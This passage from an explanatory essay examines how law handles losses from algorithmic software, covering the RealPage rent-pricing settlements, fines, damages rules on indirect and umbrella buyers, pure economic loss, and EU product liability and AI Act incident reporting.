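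The settlement terms address one way software can raise prices. Calder-Wang and Kim's test also favoured coordination among users of LRO, the RealPage program that relied less on rivals' private data. Software can raise prices without any shared data if it misjudges demand because rivals' prices move with its own. If either mechanism explains part of the $25 overcharge, some of the overcharge could persist after the settlement. Comparing rents before and after the terms took effect would help show whether it did, but all of RealPage's customers came under them at the same time, so only non-users could serve as a comparison group.

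In 2024 San Francisco became the first American city to ban rent-setting software that uses competitors' private data, and Philadelphia followed within weeks. New York's ban, in force since December 2025, covers software that collects rents or similar data from two or more landlords and recommends prices, even if the data are public. RealPage is challenging it as a restriction on free speech. A California law in force since January 2026 applies to every industry and forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or coercing anyone into adopting the algorithm's recommended price.

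These laws also regulate the practice itself. A landlord in New York breaks the law by knowingly using such software, even if tenants pay no more than they would have without it. This makes enforcement simpler, but a ban also ends any benefits of the software.

Disclosure is a milder condition. According to the House Oversight Committee (2026), the FTC's proposed policy of August 2026 treats hidden personalised pricing as potentially unfair or deceptive when consumers reasonably expect that a price does not depend on their data. The commission accepts that it lacks the power to ban the practice outright, according to InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone*.

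Sanctions licences work in the opposite direction, since they lift a restriction to correct overcompliance. Officials need evidence that lawful goods or payments are not arriving, but they don't need to know whether software, a clerk or a cautious head office stopped them. After the February 2023 earthquake, OFAC issued a 180-day licence for relief payments to Syria. It allowed American banks to rely on the sender's word that a payment qualified, unless they knew or had reason to know otherwise. This reduced the banks' risk of a fine, the main reason to refuse a lawful payment. The Treasury likewise needed only evidence of a price spike to grant extensions for Rusal's customers, not an estimate of how much each cause contributed to it.

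### Fines

A fine punishes a breach, so the authority usually has to prove the breach but not the loss. In American law, an agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal whatever its effect. European law likewise prohibits agreements whose object is to restrict competition, whatever their effect.

The size of a fine often depends on an assumed harm. American sentencing guidelines for price-fixing start from 20% of the affected sales, on the reasoning that cartels gain about 10% on average and buyers lose more than that. The European Commission starts from up to 30% of a firm's relevant yearly sales, multiplies by the number of years the infringement lasted, and caps the fine at 10% of the firm's worldwide turnover. The American starting point is about fourteen times the 1.4% overcharge that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated for rents. A rule of thumb based on ordinary cartels may therefore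 be far too severe for software that raises prices slightly, though a small fine might not deter a firm that expects to escape detection.

Public authorities have collected money from RealPage's customers, though no court has measured the harm. Greystar, a landlord that manages more than 820,000 homes, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News. The District of Columbia settled with two other landlords for $9.3 million, as Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* reports.

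Settlement payments to states can be only loosely related to local losses, as in the settlement with another landlord, LivCor. Multifamily Dive reports that Massachusetts received $649,842, or about $420 for each of its 1,541 affected flats, while Colorado received $841,500, or about $250 for each of its 3,352. Connecticut received $486,759 although it had no affected flats. The states agreed the division among themselves, and tenants' losses did not determine it.

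### Damages to named victims

Damages claims need the closest tracing because claimants must show that the breach caused their own loss. In most American and English civil cases, they must show that this is more likely than not, which differs from the 95% standard that researchers commonly use. If an estimated overcharge is 1.5 standard errors above zero, a researcher would usually call it statistically insignificant. Yet if there was no other reason to expect a rise or a fall, the chance that the true effect is above zero would be about 93%. This calculation allows only for random error. A poor comparison group could still make the estimate wrong, and defendants' experts will look for that flaw.

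American courts require stronger proof that a loss happened than of its size. The Supreme Court held in *Story Parchment* (1931) that once a claimant has proved an injury, the jury may award a reasonable estimate of the amount, because a wrongdoer should not benefit from the uncertainty it created. The EU's Damages Directive of 2014 similarly lets judges estimate a loss that is practically impossible to measure exactly, and presumes that cartels cause harm unless the defendant proves otherwise.

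A damages estimate must measure the effect of the illegal conduct alone. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), cable television customers claimed that four practices had raised prices, and their expert calculated total damages of $876 million. The trial judge accepted only one of the four as a basis for the class claim, and the expert's model could not separate its effect from the others. The Supreme Court therefore refused to let the case go ahead as a class action. A tenant's expert who measured the whole difference between the rents of software users and non-users would face the same objection, because part of the difference comes from users changing prices faster, which is lawful.

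Tenants' private claims in the RealPage litigation have mostly ended in settlements. On 15 October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359,925,000, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a web page by Robins Kaplan, a law firm that represents the renters. The case continues against other defendants. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) quotes a legal expert who said the settlement is "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing.

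If the $25 monthly estimate applied to all 4.2 million flats for the 85 months that the settlement covers, tenants would have lost about $8.9 billion. The settlement fund is about 4% of that, or roughly $1 a month for each flat, before lawyers' fees. The comparison is rough, because the estimate comes from ten cities in 2019 and the settling defendants don't manage every flat that uses the software. A settlement also reflects each side's chance of losing at trial, so the fund doesn't measure the harm. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

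The fund compensates people who paid rent directly to the owner or manager of a property licensed for the software, according to Angeion Group's settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Tenants of other landlords receive nothing from it, even if the umbrella effect raised their rents.

The private settlements also limit what public authorities can recover. In July 2026 the Tennessee judge ruled that the attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington and the District of Columbia could still seek fines and court orders, but not damages on behalf of their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. Kelley Drye's *State AGs Continue Actions Against “RealPage Landlords,” Multistate Settles for $7 Million* describes how states had warned of this outcome and argued that their cases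 were further advanced and easier to win. In the separate North Carolina case, the states have asked the judge to reject RealPage's argument that its federal settlement leaves nothing to decide in their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

### How far down the chain buyers can claim

For more than half a century, competition law has dealt with losses that pass from firm to firm. American federal law generally allows only direct buyers to claim damages. In *Hanover Shoe* (1968), a shoe manufacturer sued the company that leased it machinery. The Supreme Court did not let the company argue that the manufacturer had recovered the overcharge from its own customers, partly because a buyer of a single pair of shoes would have little reason to sue.

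The court applied the same rule to claimants in *Illinois Brick* (1977). Makers of concrete blocks had allegedly fixed prices. Masonry contractors bought the blocks, general contractors hired the masons, and the State of Illinois paid for the finished buildings. The court rejected the state's claim for damages because defendants might have to pay twice for the same overcharge and trials would become long disputes about pass-through. In 1990 it refused an exception even for a regulated utility that might have passed on the whole overcharge. A narrow exception may apply where a buyer had already agreed to take a fixed quantity at cost plus a set margin, since the contract then determines the pass-through.

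Suppose the truck stops in the invented diesel case had illegally agreed to use the software to raise prices. Under federal law, the haulier could claim three times the full ten cents a gallon, even if it had passed on every cent, but the family that paid more for food could claim nothing.

More than thirty states and the District of Columbia allow indirect buyers to claim damages in some form under their own laws, and the Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1989. The family might have a claim under one of these laws, but it would have to show how the overcharge raised the price of its food. Many of the earlier cases concerned a product that buyers resold or built into something else. An overcharge on such a product is easier to trace than one on fuel burned delivering food to a shop.

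Under European law, anyone harmed by a breach of competition law can claim compensation for the actual loss. Under the Damages Directive, a defendant may argue that the direct buyer passed on the overcharge, but must prove it. An indirect buyer must prove that the overcharge reached it, but the court presumes that some of it did if the defendant broke the law, the direct buyer paid an overcharge, and the indirect buyer bought the affected product or something derived from it or containing it. The defendant can rebut this presumption with credible evidence. A direct buyer that raised its prices can still claim the profit it lost from the resulting drop in sales.

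The European Commission's 2019 guidelines, which do not bind judges, explain how to estimate the share of an overcharge that is passed on. They recommend comparisons across time and markets, direct estimates of pass-through and simulations, and cover lost sales as well as higher prices. Economists use the same methods to trace cost increases through a supply chain, so a court can use the same evidence. The presumption would probably not help the family in the diesel case, because vegetables neither contain diesel nor derive from it.

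In *Kone* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that member states cannot entirely exclude claims for umbrella damages, the losses buyers suffer when a cartel lets firms outside it charge more. Austria's railway company had bought lifts, which it said a cartel had made more expensive, from a firm outside that cartel, and claimed about €1.8 million. Austrian law ruled out such claims because the outside firm had set its own prices. Under the ruling, the claimant must show that the cartel was liable to raise outsiders' prices in the circumstances of that market, and that its members could not have ignored this. In *Otis* (2019), the court allowed a claim from an Austrian province that had bought no lifts but had given subsidised loans for buildings. The province argued that the cartel had made those loans larger.

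| Law | Buyer from the lawbreaker | Buyer further down the chain | Buyer from an outsider who raised its price |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Three times the overcharge, with no deduction for pass-through | No damages, with narrow exceptions | Courts disagree |
| US states that allow indirect claims | Usually yes | Yes, under varying conditions | Varies, with few cases |
| EU | Actual loss, minus any part the defendant proves was passed on | The part that reached the buyer | Yes, if the cartel's members could have foreseen it |

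A right to claim does not make the causal links easier to prove. In Britain, which kept similar rules after leaving the EU, Walter Merricks sued Mastercard on behalf of tens of millions of consumers. He argued that shops had passed illegally high card fees on to all their customers, including those who paid in cash, and put the loss at up to £14 billion. In 2024 the Competition Appeal Tribunal found that the cross-border fees condemned by the European Commission had not driven the domestic fees that made up most of the claim. The claim therefore lost most of its value before pass-through to shoppers could matter much. Merricks later settled for £200 million, about 1.4% of the original figure.

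### Where liability stops

Outside competition law, courts in many countries refuse compensation for most pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. In the English case *Spartan Steel* (1972), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory £368 for metal damaged in the furnace and £400 for the profit on it, but not £1,767 for the profit on four more melts that the power cut prevented. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo gave the usual reason in 1931, warning of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

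Under this rule, a shop that runs short because a bank's software wrongly held its supplier's payment has little chance of compensation from the bank. Sanctions law also protects the bank. American law shields people who act in good faith to comply with sanctions, and the EU's Russia regulations protect banks that freeze or withhold money in good faith unless the claimant proves negligence. Even the supplier would therefore struggle to recover its loss.

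Legislators can change which losses are recoverable. The American Oil Pollution Act of 1990 lets businesses claim lost profits after a spill even if no oil touched their property. After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, BP agreed to a settlement that presumed a causal link for businesses in the areas closest to the Gulf coast. Many businesses further away qualified if their revenue fell by at least 8.5% over three months in 2010 and then rose by 5% in 2011. Claimants therefore did not have to trace each loss to the spill, but BP complained that the settlement paid firms whose losses had other causes, including a phone shop that had burned down.

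The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI. A court may presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data, with exclusions for property and data used for work. Its preamble excludes pure economic loss as a ground for liability, so a family that pays more for food has no claim. A patient who falls ill because defective screening software stopped a medicine might have one, though courts have not yet tested such a long causal chain. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to prove that an AI system's output resulted from someone's fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

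The AI Act's incident reports will also miss most of these losses. The act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" allows for long chains of cause and effect, but the listed harms do not include higher prices. A market crash that reverses within minutes would not count as an irreversible disruption either. The act's main reporting duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, and its list of such systems does not include software that sets fuel prices, trades futures or checks sanctions lists.

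### Errors in both directions

Supporters of tracing can point to the people the rules on direct buyers leave out. If courts count only the haulier's loss, a firm may face a claim from customers who passed on their costs and lost little, while the families who bore the loss get nothing. The threat of umbrella claims also gives a software vendor a reason to consider how its clients' prices affect the rest of the market.

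The Supreme Court's concerns in *Illinois Brick* still apply. A family that loses $4.00 a year will not hire an economist to prove it, and the cost of proving thousands of such losses could exceed the losses. When harm is spread this thinly, a fine or a condition on the software is usually a better remedy than damages, because neither requires identifying each victim's share.

Uncertain estimates can also lead authorities to penalize useful systems. An authority that looked only at American rents during the recovery would have missed the software's rent cuts in the recession. Liability could also make some harms worse. If banks had to compensate everyone hurt by a false alert, while still facing large fines for a missed match, some would probably stop serving risky countries, which would not help the exporters who had lost their banking links.

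Uncertainty can also benefit the operators of harmful systems. A seller accused of raising prices can point to nearby competitors that charge similar prices, even if they raised theirs because it did. A defendant can also present an estimate as proof of no effect because its range includes zero, even though the range also includes large losses.

The party that holds the data has an advantage in both disputes. If a claimant must prove harm from records that only the software's owner has, the owner gains by keeping few records. Courts can reduce this advantage by ordering disclosure, as the Damages Directive allows, or by shifting the burden of proof to a firm that did not keep the logs it should have. A firm with good logs could also use them to defend itself. A landlord who could show that the program would have recommended the same rent without competitors' data would have a much stronger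 defense than one who could only point to the uncertainty of the tenants' estimate.
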